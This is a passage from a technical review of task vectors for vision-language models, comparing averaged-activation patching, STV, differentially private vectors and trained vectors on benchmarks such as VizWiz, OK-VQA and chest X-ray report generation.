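| 8 | 44.3 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
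| 16 | 46.9 | – | – |
| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 51.4 |

(The vector scores for four and eight demonstrations are averages over five random seeds, which is why the first differs slightly from the 45.6 above.)

Qwen-VL does better with 16 or more demonstrations in its prompt than with the headline vector. Prompt accuracy rises at every step and only the rate of improvement slows, although Huang and colleagues describe these results as a degradation. A vector from 100 runs, each with as many demonstrations as the prompt, beats the prompt by 3 to 7 points. It needs far more labeled data, about 2,500 examples in the last row compared with the prompt's 25.

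Doubling the number of runs improved accuracy a lot with four demonstrations per run, barely improved it with 20, and lowered it by 5 points with 25. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method saturates, but saturation alone wouldn't explain the drop. The random draw that selects the heads may have contributed. On Flowers, a dataset of flower species, accuracy stopped improving after 100 examples.

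Choosing good demonstrations raised the score more than adding runs did. When Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that picks examples representative of the whole pool, the score of the four-demonstration vector rose from 45.6% to 58.1%. They don't report testing the same examples in the model's prompt, so prompting might have improved just as much.

They also tested the effect of bad demonstrations by replacing one in four with an example from the other dataset. On VizWiz, the vector lost 2.2 points and the prompt lost 1.0. On OK-VQA, neither lost more than half a point.

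### Species that the vector has never covered

Flowers has 102 species of flower, and CUB has 200 species of bird. In both tests, the prompt shows two labeled pictures of different species and a third picture that belongs to one of them. The model answers A or B. Huang and colleagues made each vector from 30% of the species and tested it on the other 70%. They kept the two labeled pictures in the prompt and compared accuracy with and without patching:

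| Accuracy (%) | Flowers, prompt only | Flowers, with vector | CUB, prompt only | CUB, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 55.0 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| Idefics2 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Mantis | 87.4 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

Guessing would score 50%, so Qwen-VL could barely do the task without the vector. The other models, which could already do it, gained between 1.0 and 5.7 points.

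The test species are new, so the vector can't contain their names or appearance. It more likely encodes how to handle this kind of prompt, for instance by comparing the three pictures and answering with a letter. The model may not even compare the pictures, because the two answer options name the species, and a model that can already recognize the species could ignore the labeled pictures. Huang and colleagues don't report a baseline with a few complete worked examples in the prompt, which would show whether Qwen-VL needed the averaged activations or just a clearer demonstration of the format.

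### Using the same heads for another dataset

Heads selected on one dataset also worked on a similar one. In VILA-1.5, Huang and colleagues patched average activations from OK-VQA into heads selected on VizWiz. The model then scored 38.3% on OK-VQA, compared with 36.5% with eight demonstrations and 40.6% with heads selected on OK-VQA. Using heads selected on Flowers gave 89.9% on CUB, about the same as using heads selected on CUB (89.7%).

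A user could therefore run the search once and then compute only new averages for each related task. However, both pairs of datasets share almost the same prompt format. *Where and What Matters* (2025), which proposes a faster way to choose heads, reports that the useful locations vary considerably across tasks and models.

### Memory and time

Huang and colleagues measured the costs for VILA-1.5 on VizWiz:

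| | No demonstrations | Four | Eight | 16 | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory (GB) | 17.4 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Minutes per 100 runs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Once the vector exists, a patched run uses about the same resources as a run on the query alone. The last column is higher than the first, so it must include some of the resources used to make the vector. The 19.8 GB peak occurs while the model processes the demonstrations.

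The 1.9 minutes are harder to interpret, but a rough calculation comes close. The search for heads needs 3,200 runs without demonstrations, which take about 35 minutes at 1.1 minutes per 100. The 100 runs with four demonstrations add 2.7 minutes. Spread over the 4,319 questions in the VizWiz validation set, this comes to 0.9 minutes per 100 questions. Adding the 1.1 minutes needed to answer them gives 2.0. If this calculation is roughly right, using the vector takes less total time than keeping 16 demonstrations in the prompt after about 1,700 queries.

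### Fine-tuning and earlier task vectors

Huang and colleagues also compared their vector with fine-tuning on the same number of VizWiz examples, and with their own adaptations of two earlier kinds of task vector:

| Accuracy (%) | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, no demonstrations | 35.2 | 58.6 |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues' method) | 36.4 | 59.0 |
| Visual task vector (Hojel and colleagues' method) | 37.0 | 58.9 |
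| Huang and colleagues' vector | 45.6 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuned on VizWiz | 62.0 | 25.1 |

Fine-tuning was better by 16 points on VizWiz, but the fine-tuned model scored only 25.1% on OK-VQA. It is unclear how much fine-tuning lowered that score, because the paper identifies the model as Qwen-VL in one place and VILA-1.5 in another. The drop would be from 58.6% for Qwen-VL, but only from 32.8% for VILA-1.5.

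The OK-VQA comparison is also uneven, because the 62.0% score comes from a vector made from OK-VQA examples, while the fine-tuned model was trained only on VizWiz. A fair test would patch the complete VizWiz vector, including its averages, into OK-VQA queries. Forgetting also matters less in practice, because a user can keep the original weights and switch to them for other tasks.

The comparison put the two earlier methods at a disadvantage. For the visual task vector, Huang and colleagues averaged over only ten runs with one demonstration each, and they kept a demonstration in the prompt while searching for heads. Hojel and colleagues' own version used 100 prompts and matched the search to the final format. For the function vector, Huang and colleagues used layer 20 without trying others, although Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors often need a search over settings to work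 well. The comparison shows that the new method beats these versions, but it doesn't show that separating values from locations is the reason.

### Does the vector encode 400 demonstrations?

Huang and colleagues write that their vector encodes 400 examples. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), which adds privacy protection to the method, also describes it as combining information from hundreds of examples. All 400 examples contribute to the average, but each run includes at most four of them.

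Write a head's output in run $t$ as $z_t = m_4 + \varepsilon_t$. Here $m_4$ is the expected output after four demonstrations, and $\varepsilon_t$ depends on the particular demonstrations and query in that run. The average is then

$$\mu = m_4 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

If the runs are independent, the typical size of the last term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, or 10 for 100 runs. More runs therefore bring the average closer to $m_4$, the output for a typical four-demonstration prompt, rather than to $m_{400}$, the output the model would produce with all 400 demonstrations in one prompt.

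Many short prompts might still have roughly the same effect as one long prompt if the effects of single demonstrations add up here roughly as they do in text-only models. But when a rule becomes clear only from comparing many examples, no run on a short prompt would capture it.

Results from VILA-1.5 suggest that most of the 400 demonstrations are unnecessary. A vector from a single run with four demonstrations scored 57.4% on VizWiz and 40.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 55.2% and 40.6% for the vector from 100 such runs. Qwen-VL improved with more runs, but it improved more with longer prompts. With 800 demonstrations in total, 100 runs with eight demonstrations each scored 50.4%, while 200 runs with four each scored 48.3%.

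In VILA-1.5's single-run result on VizWiz, a vector made from four demonstrations scored 18 points higher than four demonstrations left in the prompt, which scored 39.3%. The difference most likely comes from the search for heads, which had access to 100 more labeled examples. As with MAE-VQGAN, running the search with average activations from the wrong task would show how much the values themselves contribute.

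None of the four vision-language models could accept 400 image demonstrations in one prompt, so Huang and colleagues couldn't compare the vector with the prompt it is supposed to compress. They did make this comparison in a text-only model, Llama 3 8B:

| Accuracy (%) | Ten demonstrations | 400 demonstrations | Vector from 100 runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 65.2 | 68.5 | 76.7 |
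| Antonyms | 56.0 | 57.6 | 61.7 |

A compressed copy of the long prompt should score about the same as the prompt or slightly lower. The vector scores 8.2 and 4.1 points higher, so its advantage can't come from preserving the 400 demonstrations. The search is again the obvious explanation.

### Learning when to say "unanswerable"

Some VizWiz photographs are too blurry or badly framed for the question to be answered. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) puts the share of unanswerable questions at about 32%. A model that always answered "unanswerable" would therefore score around 32%, higher than VILA-1.5 (28.0%) and Idefics2 (31.3%) scored without demonstrations. In principle, VILA-1.5 could have gained most of its 27 points on these questions.

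Demonstrations in a prompt can have a similar effect. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, point out that a model that answers "I don't know" gets no credit when the reference answer is "unanswerable". They gave six models increasing numbers of demonstrations on three datasets (VizWiz, a set of math questions, and a captioning dataset). The models' scores on the standard metrics rose a little with more demonstrations. When a language model judged the same answers by meaning or quality instead, scores without demonstrations were higher and the improvement almost disappeared.

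The wording of the answer can't fully explain Huang and colleagues' results, because their VizWiz prompt told the model to respond "unanswerable" when necessary, whichever method they were testing. But that instruction alone may not teach a model how bad a photograph has to be to warrant that response. The search for heads is well suited to teaching this. Its loss covers only the first token of the answer, and for about a third of the questions that token begins the word "unanswerable", so making it more probable is an easy way to reduce the loss.

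The small gains on OK-VQA, which has no special answer of this kind, fit the explanation. But the vector also beat eight demonstrations on two other datasets, scoring 34.9% against 26.4% on ChartQA (questions about charts) and 51.0% against 47.1% on TextVQA. Huang and colleagues don't report separate VizWiz scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which would show how much of the gain on that dataset comes from declining to answer.

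### Putting hundreds of images in the prompt

Some models can take the long prompt directly. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 image demonstrations. On ten classification datasets, the best number of demonstrations raised scores by an average of 17 points in both models. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since picking the best number after testing favors lucky results.

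| Score (%), Gemini 1.5 Pro | No demonstrations | Best number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 36.2 | 74.2 |
| Eye diseases (FIVES) | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Skin diseases (HAM10000) | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| Pet breeds (Oxford Pets) | 85.3 | 97.4 |
| Drug binding (DrugOOD Assay) | 48.0 | 55.5 |

On EuroSAT, Gemini's best score was 31 points higher than its score with ten demonstrations. Answer format is a hard way to explain this gain, because ten demonstrations should be plenty to teach a model what an answer looks like in a dataset with ten categories. An average over four-demonstration runs might miss this kind of benefit.

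GPT-4o often got worse with the first few demonstrations and recovered only with many more. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit from demonstrations at all.

Open models have since gained much longer contexts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongBench*, tested 46 open and closed models on prompts of up to 128K tokens, which hold about 500 images. The 400 demonstrations that were far too many for Qwen-VL would fit in a prompt of that length. In their classification tests, they replaced class names with numbers, so a model had to learn from the prompt which number belonged to which class.

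| Classification accuracy (%) | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.5 | 97.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 98.5 | 91.0 | 80.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 98.0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6 | 78.5 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97.6 | 75.0 | 8.5 |

The number of classes also rises, from 5 in the shortest prompts to 50 in the longest, so length isn't the only reason for the decline. Random guessing among 50 classes would score 2%, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B still learned a good deal from its 500 or so images, while InternVL3-8B learned very little.

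A longer context also doesn't guarantee room for more demonstrations, since a large image can take up thousands of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests on edited images, 16 or 32 demonstrations could push a prompt past 100,000 tokens. At about 3,000 tokens each, 400 demonstrations would need 1.2 million tokens. Accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations up to 32, the most they tried, but it fluctuated in Qwen3.5 and the smallest Qwen2.5-VL.

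Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when the prompt is short. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) asked 11 open models to sort small photographs into four classes, and eight became less accurate as demonstrations were added. Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 94% to 43% after a single correctly labeled demonstration and to 38% with 64. A shortage of context space can't explain a drop that begins with the first example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, fell from 88% to 12% before partly recovering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96% with eight demonstrations and could also learn made-up labels, with accuracy rising from 24% to 61%. Rostami used only about 25 test pictures per condition, so the figures are rough, but the largest drops are far too big to be noise.

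Rostami also tried replacing the demonstrations with an injected vector, computed as the difference between activations with and without them. This didn't repair a model whose accuracy had collapsed. Rostami argues that a vector can only move a computation the model already performs, so a model that can't use demonstrations will produce a useless vector.

The Mantis results seem to contradict this, because demonstrations in the prompt lowered its VizWiz accuracy while the task vector raised it by almost 15 points. The search for heads may explain the difference, since Rostami's injection involved no training. Or Mantis may have formed useful activations but failed to apply them, as seems to happen when text examples precede an image query.

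### When compression is still worthwhile

The method was originally meant to fit more examples into a short context, but that reason for using it is weaker now than in 2024. A better reason is that a prompt with hundreds of images takes time and memory to process for every query.

Besides storing processed demonstrations for reuse, there are other ways to reduce the processing they require. Jiang and colleagues put up to 50 queries into one request so that the queries shared one set of demonstrations, and with a suitable number of queries accuracy didn't fall substantially. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a trained compressor that shortens text-only prompts to an eighth of their length. At that ratio, 400 images of 256 tokens each would take 12,800 tokens, still too many for Qwen-VL but well within a 128K context. Choosing examples carefully can also keep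 the prompt short. The method in *The Value of Being Wrong* uses only 12 to 20 demonstrations.

Task vectors make the most sense for an open model that answers thousands of short questions of the same kind, especially if it makes poor use of demonstrations in its prompt. Users of closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini can't use them because those models don't give access to their activations. Anyone who has 500 labeled examples for making a vector could fine-tune on them instead, which scored much higher on VizWiz. Open models with 128K contexts now make it possible to directly compare one long prompt, a task vector and a small trained adapter, using the same 500 examples for each.

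## Choosing better heads and values, and protecting the demonstrations

Huang and colleagues' method selects attention heads by a random draw and patches one average activation into each. *Where and What Matters* points out that repeating the search picks different heads, some of which have little or no effect on the answer. It also points out that averaging hundreds of activations loses details that distinguish one demonstration from another.

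A search that picks different heads each time may still work equally well, because several heads can carry the same information. But a search that gives the same result each time would be easier to trust. The paper's alternative, STV (sensitivity-aware task vector insertion), replaces the search for heads with a direct measurement and keeps several candidate values for each head.

### How STV chooses heads and values

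STV runs the model on a query with four demonstrations, then on the same query alone. For a given head, let $u_t$ be its output with the demonstrations and $v_t$ its output without them, both for query $t$. The head's sensitivity $s$ is the average distance between the two over $T$ queries:

$$s = \frac{\lVert u_1 - v_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert u_T - v_T \rVert}{T}$$

STV keeps the 64 most sensitive of the 1,024 heads in each of the two models tested. For each of these heads, it groups the outputs recorded with demonstrations into 16 clusters, whose centers are the candidates for patching.

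A REINFORCE search then learns which center to use. Each head $k$ has 16 trainable scores $\alpha^{(k)}$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities $p^{(k)}$. The method samples one center $i_k$ for every head, patches them all in, and measures the loss on a labeled example. The reward $r$ is the negative of that loss, and the search minimizes

$$-\sum_k \log p^{(k)}_{i_k}\,\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

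summed over the labeled examples. Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the running mean makes the search less noisy. At the end, STV takes the most probable center for each head, so the final choice doesn't depend on a random draw.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers and gives these results for four queries:

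| Query | Output without demonstrations | Output with demonstrations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | (4.0, 6.0) | 5 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) | (4.2, 5.8) | 5 |
| 3 | (0.0, 1.0) | (0.0, 4.0) | 3 |
| 4 | (0.2, 1.2) | (0.2, 4.2) | 3 |

The head's sensitivity is 4, so STV would choose it over a head that moves by only 0.3. With two clusters, the centers are (4.1, 5.9) and (0.1, 4.1). The plain average is (2.1, 5.0), which isn't close to anything the head produced.

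Both centers start with a probability of 0.5. Suppose patching in (4.1, 5.9) gives a loss of 0.4 and patching in (0.1, 4.1) gives a loss of 0.8. If the running mean of the reward is −0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the fraction in the formula is +1 for the better center and −1 for the worse one. After one sample of each, a plain step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves their scores to 0.1 and −0.1, and the better center's probability rises to 0.55.

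A large movement doesn't prove that a head affects the answer. The formula doesn't adjust for the usual size of a head's output, so heads with large outputs tend to rank higher. Adding four pictures to a prompt could also change activations for reasons unrelated to the task. In MAE-VQGAN, choosing positions by a similar score worked worse than choosing at random.

The ranking does seem useful here, though. Patching more of the top-ranked heads in Qwen-VL raised accuracy on VizWiz from 35.2% to 49.2%, but accuracy fell sharply beyond 300 heads. Choosing among cluster centers added another 9.1 points, giving the headline score of 58.3%. It is unclear which settings produced that score, because the paper's stated settings are 64 heads and 16 clusters, but its test of cluster centers used 300 heads, and accuracy improved up to about 32 clusters.

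### Results and their baselines

The paper tests STV on five datasets: VizWiz, OK-VQA, the flower and bird datasets that Huang and colleagues used, and DTD, which contains pictures of textures.

| Accuracy (%) | VizWiz | OK-VQA | DTD | Flowers | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, "zero-shot" | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-VL, four demonstrations | 42.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
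| Qwen-VL, averages | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-VL, STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 |
| Idefics2, "zero-shot" | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| Idefics2, four demonstrations | 40.8 | 51.5 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| Idefics2, averages | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
| Idefics2, STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 76.8 |

STV has the highest score in every column for both models. Seven of the 16 averages printed in *Where and What Matters* don't match the scores beside them, and the last column above corrects them. The printed averages understate STV's lead over the averaging method, which is 4.8 points in Qwen-VL and 3.2 in Idefics2, not 3.2 and 2.4.

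The baselines are a bigger concern. The paper gives 54.6% for Qwen-VL with four demonstrations on OK-VQA, but Huang and colleagues reported 62.0% both for the same model and for their averaging method. STV's 61.9% does not improve on either of their results.

The "zero-shot" label also looks wrong for classification. Three of the four scores for flowers and birds exactly match Huang and colleagues' results for prompts with one labeled picture of each of the two species. The averaging method's scores on these datasets also match results from prompts with labeled pictures. If STV ran without labeled pictures, as the paper's description of its prompts suggests, the methods were tested under different conditions.

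STV's 12.7-point lead on VizWiz with Qwen-VL depends on comparing it with a weak version of the averaging method. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the averaging method reached 58.1% with representative demonstrations and STV reached 61.9%, which reduces the lead to 3.8 points. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* reports 54.6% for the averaging method with eight demonstrations per run. STV still appears to be better on VizWiz, but probably by much less than 12.7 points.

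The paper also compares STV with a score of 49.8%, which it attributes to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. Huang and colleagues reported that score for 25 demonstrations, and 32 plus a query wouldn't fit in Qwen-VL's prompt.

Bad demonstrations hurt STV less than they hurt the averaging method. Adding examples from another dataset lowered STV's score on VizWiz by 0.7 points, while the averaging method lost 2.2 points in a similar test. Keeping several clusters may help because the search can avoid a center made mostly from bad examples.

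STV took 88 seconds to find the heads, compared with 6,000 for the averaging method's search. The 88 seconds probably don't include learning which centers to patch, because measuring sensitivity on 100 queries takes 200 runs, which alone would take about 98 seconds at the reported 0.49 seconds per run. The 6,000 seconds cover the whole REINFORCE search. STV may well be faster overall, but these figures don't show by how much.

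A model fine-tuned on VizWiz still scored higher on it than STV did, reaching 62.0%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model, reached 44.3%. The LoRA settings may have been poor, since the gap between these two ways of training the same model is so large.

### When a single vector is worse than none

*Where and What Matters* also tests three simpler methods from research on text models: Hendel and colleagues' task vector, Todd and colleagues' function vector, and the in-context vector. The in-context vector comes from a principal component analysis of activations, which finds the directions in which they vary most.

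| Accuracy (%) | Qwen-VL, VizWiz | Qwen-VL, average | Idefics2, Flowers | Idefics2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 35.2 | 52.0 | 82.8 | 68.8 |
| Task vector | 36.7 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| Function vector | 40.5 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| In-context vector | 37.2 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 45.1 |

All three lower the average in both models. In Qwen-VL, they do slightly better than no vector on VizWiz but worse on the other four datasets, and in Idefics2 they do worse on all five. A later method for text models, I2CL, raised Qwen-VL's average to 57.2% but lowered Idefics2's to 57.3%.

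Yet a single vector worked well in Idefics2 when Luo and colleagues used it to name capitals or food colors. Their prompt contained only a picture, so there was no task information for patching to erase. In OK-VQA, each prompt already contains a question, and the questions differ widely. They share only the task of answering briefly in a certain format. Patching in an activation averaged over other questions can erase information about the current one.

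The flower test shows this more clearly. The model must choose between two species, and different demonstrations have different correct answers. An average over them can encode that the answer is one of two options, but not which option fits the new picture. With the task vector, Idefics2 scores 51.0%, about what random guessing would give.

Poor settings may explain part of the failure. Huang and colleagues found that a function vector left Qwen-VL's OK-VQA score almost unchanged, while here it lowered the score by 5 points. But Dong and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect trouble even with good settings. In their simplified transformer, $n$ demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ let the model estimate a task matrix proportional to

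$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

The single blended demonstration in their conjecture has the input $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and the output $\sum_i \beta_i y_i$, where the $\beta_i$ are weights. The estimate is then

$$W' = \left(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\right)\left(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\right)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, however many demonstrations went into the vector. Consider a task that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). With one demonstration of each, the two estimates are

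$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $W'$ gives each demonstration a weight of one half. $W$ performs the swap correctly. $W'$ turns both inputs into (¼, ¼), an even mixture of the two answers. It preserves the set of possible answers but loses the link between each input and its answer.

Dong and colleagues tried to get around this limit by keeping several demonstrations in the prompt and patching a different vector into the arrow of each one. On two-way tasks such as switching the case of a letter, Llama-13B scored as follows:

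| Vectors patched in | No demonstrations | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 56.5 | 67.2 |
| One, at the last arrow | 50.7 | 62.4 | 70.4 |
| One at every arrow | – | 64.5 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add about 2 points. Putting four demonstrations back into the prompt raises the single vector's score by 20 points, so the demonstrations still supply much that the vector lacks.

Patching selected heads avoids part of the problem because the remaining heads can still carry information about the query. STV also patches different values at many layers, so it isn't equivalent to one blended demonstration. These differences could explain why STV and the averaging method work on these datasets while single vectors fail. However, Dong and colleagues tested only text models, and STV's values are still fixed before the query arrives.

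### Protecting individual demonstrations

The demonstrations used to build a task vector may include medical images or private documents. The vector is an average of the activations they produce, so someone who can query the patched model might be able to tell whether a particular record was included. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* adds a mathematical privacy guarantee to the averaging method.

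The guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much the result can depend on any one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the randomized procedure that makes the vector. For every set of possible results $O$, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, here 0.00001. Suppose an attacker knows that one of two records is in the dataset and considers them equally likely. Ignoring δ, seeing the vector can raise the attacker's confidence in the correct record to at most 73% when ε is 1 and 99% when ε is 5. The guarantee covers single records, so it is weaker for a person who contributes several.

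Averaging suits this kind of protection because each record has less influence as the number of records grows. The procedure also draws on the privacy budget only once, when it makes the vector, so any number of queries can then use the vector without weakening the guarantee. Earlier methods for text draw on the budget for each demonstration or generated token, which uses it up quickly when one image takes up hundreds of tokens.

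The method works in four steps:

1. It divides the private examples into $m = 100$ separate chunks, so that each example affects only one chunk. For questions about images, a chunk has eight demonstrations and a query, which makes 900 examples in all.
2. It runs the model on each chunk and records the head outputs at the last token. If the combined outputs of a layer have a length greater than $C = 1$, it scales them down to that length. This step is called clipping.
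3. It averages the clipped outputs over the chunks and adds random noise from a normal distribution to every number.
4. It uses REINFORCE to choose which heads to patch with the noisy averages. One version runs this search on public data, so the search adds no privacy cost. The other uses private data and adds noise when picking one of 12 candidate sets of heads.

The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the average. For $L$ layers, the paper gives this limit and the standard deviation of the noise as

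$$\Delta = \frac{\sqrt{L}\,C}{m}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With 32 layers and ε = 1, Δ is 0.057 and σ is 0.27. (The researchers used a more exact calibration that needs somewhat less noise.)

The proof has two gaps. First, replacing a record can reverse the direction of a clipped output without changing its length, which moves the average by 2Δ instead of Δ. The noise should therefore be twice as large. Without that change, the stated ε of 1 is really about 2. Second, in the fully private version, the 12 candidate sets of heads come from a search on private data without added noise, and the proof covers only the final choice among them.

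### How much accuracy the noise costs

On VizWiz, Qwen-VL scored about 35% without demonstrations, 54.6% with the ordinary averages, and 50.4% with private averages (ε = 1) and a public search for heads. The private vector therefore kept about 78% of the ordinary method's improvement. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* describes the result as keeping 92% of the ordinary method's performance, which includes the accuracy the model had without demonstrations.

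Even that figure is uncertain, because the paper's tests of other settings give two different results for what appears to be the same setup: 49.1% with a spread of 10.3 points over three random seeds, and 52.0% with a spread of 1.2. Where the ordinary vector helped little, as in OK-VQA (2.0 points), the private version had little improvement to lose. In Idefics2, the private version with public data beat the ordinary one on VizWiz, by 59.0% to 56.5%, but failed on two sets of medical questions, the kind of data that most needs protection.

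Surprisingly, the method works despite this much noise, which should leave little of the original average. A layer's 32 heads output 4,096 numbers in total. Clipping limits their combined length to at most 1, so their typical size is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. The noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 0.27, which is 17 times larger. With the more exact calibration, it would still be more than ten times larger.

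Some results suggest that the exact values don't matter much. Raising the number of chunks from 50 to 1,000 cuts the noise to a twentieth, yet accuracy on VizWiz stayed between 48.7 and 50.6%. On the flower dataset, the private vector scored 96.2%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clipping removes extreme activations and that noise can make a model more robust. Another possible explanation is that the search selects heads whose normal output interferes with the task, so replacing that output with almost anything could help.

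Accuracy rose when the researchers raised ε to 5, as it should if the averages contain useful information. Running the same search with pure noise instead of the averages would show how much the averages contribute. If pure noise worked equally well, the values would reveal little about the demonstrations, but they also wouldn't encode the task.

### Writing medical reports

Nearly all tests of task vectors so far use answers of only a few words. A chest X-ray report is several sentences long and mostly made up of standard phrases, and whether it is correct depends on the few words that name the findings.

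*In-Context Learning for Zero-shot Medical Report Generation* (2024) adapts the averaging idea to this task by averaging the last activation from each demonstration and combining the result with the first activation of a new query. In *Advancing In-Context Learning for Efficient and Stable Medical Report Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain average with Principal In-Context Vectors. They used principal component analysis to find directions in the activations that stay stable when the input changes slightly, then injected them into new queries. They report that this improved the generated medical reports on four benchmarks, both for models with no training on the task and for fully trained ones.

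A fixed vector gives the model the same push at every word, even after its report has taken a different course from the demonstrations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, tested a method called DIVE that adjusts the push as the report develops. At each token, a small trained network computes the change from the current activation $h_t$:

$$\delta_t = W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma\left(W_{\text{down}}\,h_t\right)$$

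The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the activation to 16 numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to full size. During training, disease-related words count eight times as much as ordinary words, and the stop signal counts five times as much.

They compared DIVE with LIVE, a trained vector that stays fixed. RadGraph scores measure whether a report mentions the right medical entities and relations, and CheXbert scores measure whether it has the right findings from a list of 14 categories. These are the results for LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on two collections of chest X-rays:

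| Score (%) | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | LIVE | DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph | 11.3 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert | 34.2 | 41.9 | 16.0 | 37.4 |
| CheXpert Plus, RadGraph | 4.8 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| CheXpert Plus, CheXbert | 24.6 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 43.6 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed vector improved the RadGraph score but cut the CheXbert score by more than half. DIVE beat the fixed vector on every measure, though demonstrations in the prompt still gave the best CheXbert score on MIMIC-CXR.

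Adjusting the push explains only part of DIVE's advantage. Without the extra weight on disease words and stopping, DIVE scored 23.3% on CheXbert for CheXpert Plus, below both the fixed vector and the model with no demonstrations. Adding that weight raised the score to 43.6%. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the adjusting network alone beat the fixed vector on both measures, scoring 19.5% on RadGraph and 28.8% on CheXbert.

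The demonstrations in these tests were written reports without their X-rays. The model could learn from them how reports are worded and which findings are common, but not how a finding looks in an image. DIVE had to get that from the 1,000 X-rays with reports in its training set and from LLaVA-Med's earlier training.

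## Vectors trained to imitate demonstrations

LIVE, whose fixed vector scored below DIVE on chest X-ray reports, is one of the methods that learn a vector by gradient descent instead of extracting it from the model's activations. The model's weights stay frozen. Most of these methods start from the same algebraic description of how demonstrations change an attention head's output.

### The shift that demonstrations cause

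In attention, each token has a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Take one token of the query, and let $q$ be the vector that the head compares with the keys. Token $i$ receives attention in proportion to $\exp(q \cdot k_i)$. If $Z_D$ is the sum of these terms over the demonstrations and $Z_Q$ is the sum over the query's own tokens, the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations is

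$$\mu = \frac{Z_D}{Z_D + Z_Q}$$

In the identity $u = w\,u' + b$ from the background section, $w$ is then $1-\mu$ and $b$ is $\mu d$, where $d$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the demonstrations. Rearranging shows that the demonstrations add a shift, $\mu\,(d-u')$, to the output $u'$ that the head would give without them:

$$u = (1-\mu)\,u' + \mu\,d = u' + \mu\,(d - u')$$

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* that the size of this shift depends on the query, because μ does.

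Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and attending only to the demonstrations gives $d = (0, 4)$. Three queries might then look like this:

| Query | Output without demonstrations | μ | Output with demonstrations | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.25 | (1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.75 | (0.5, 3) | (−1.5, 3) |
| C | (0, 2) | 0.25 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 0.5) |

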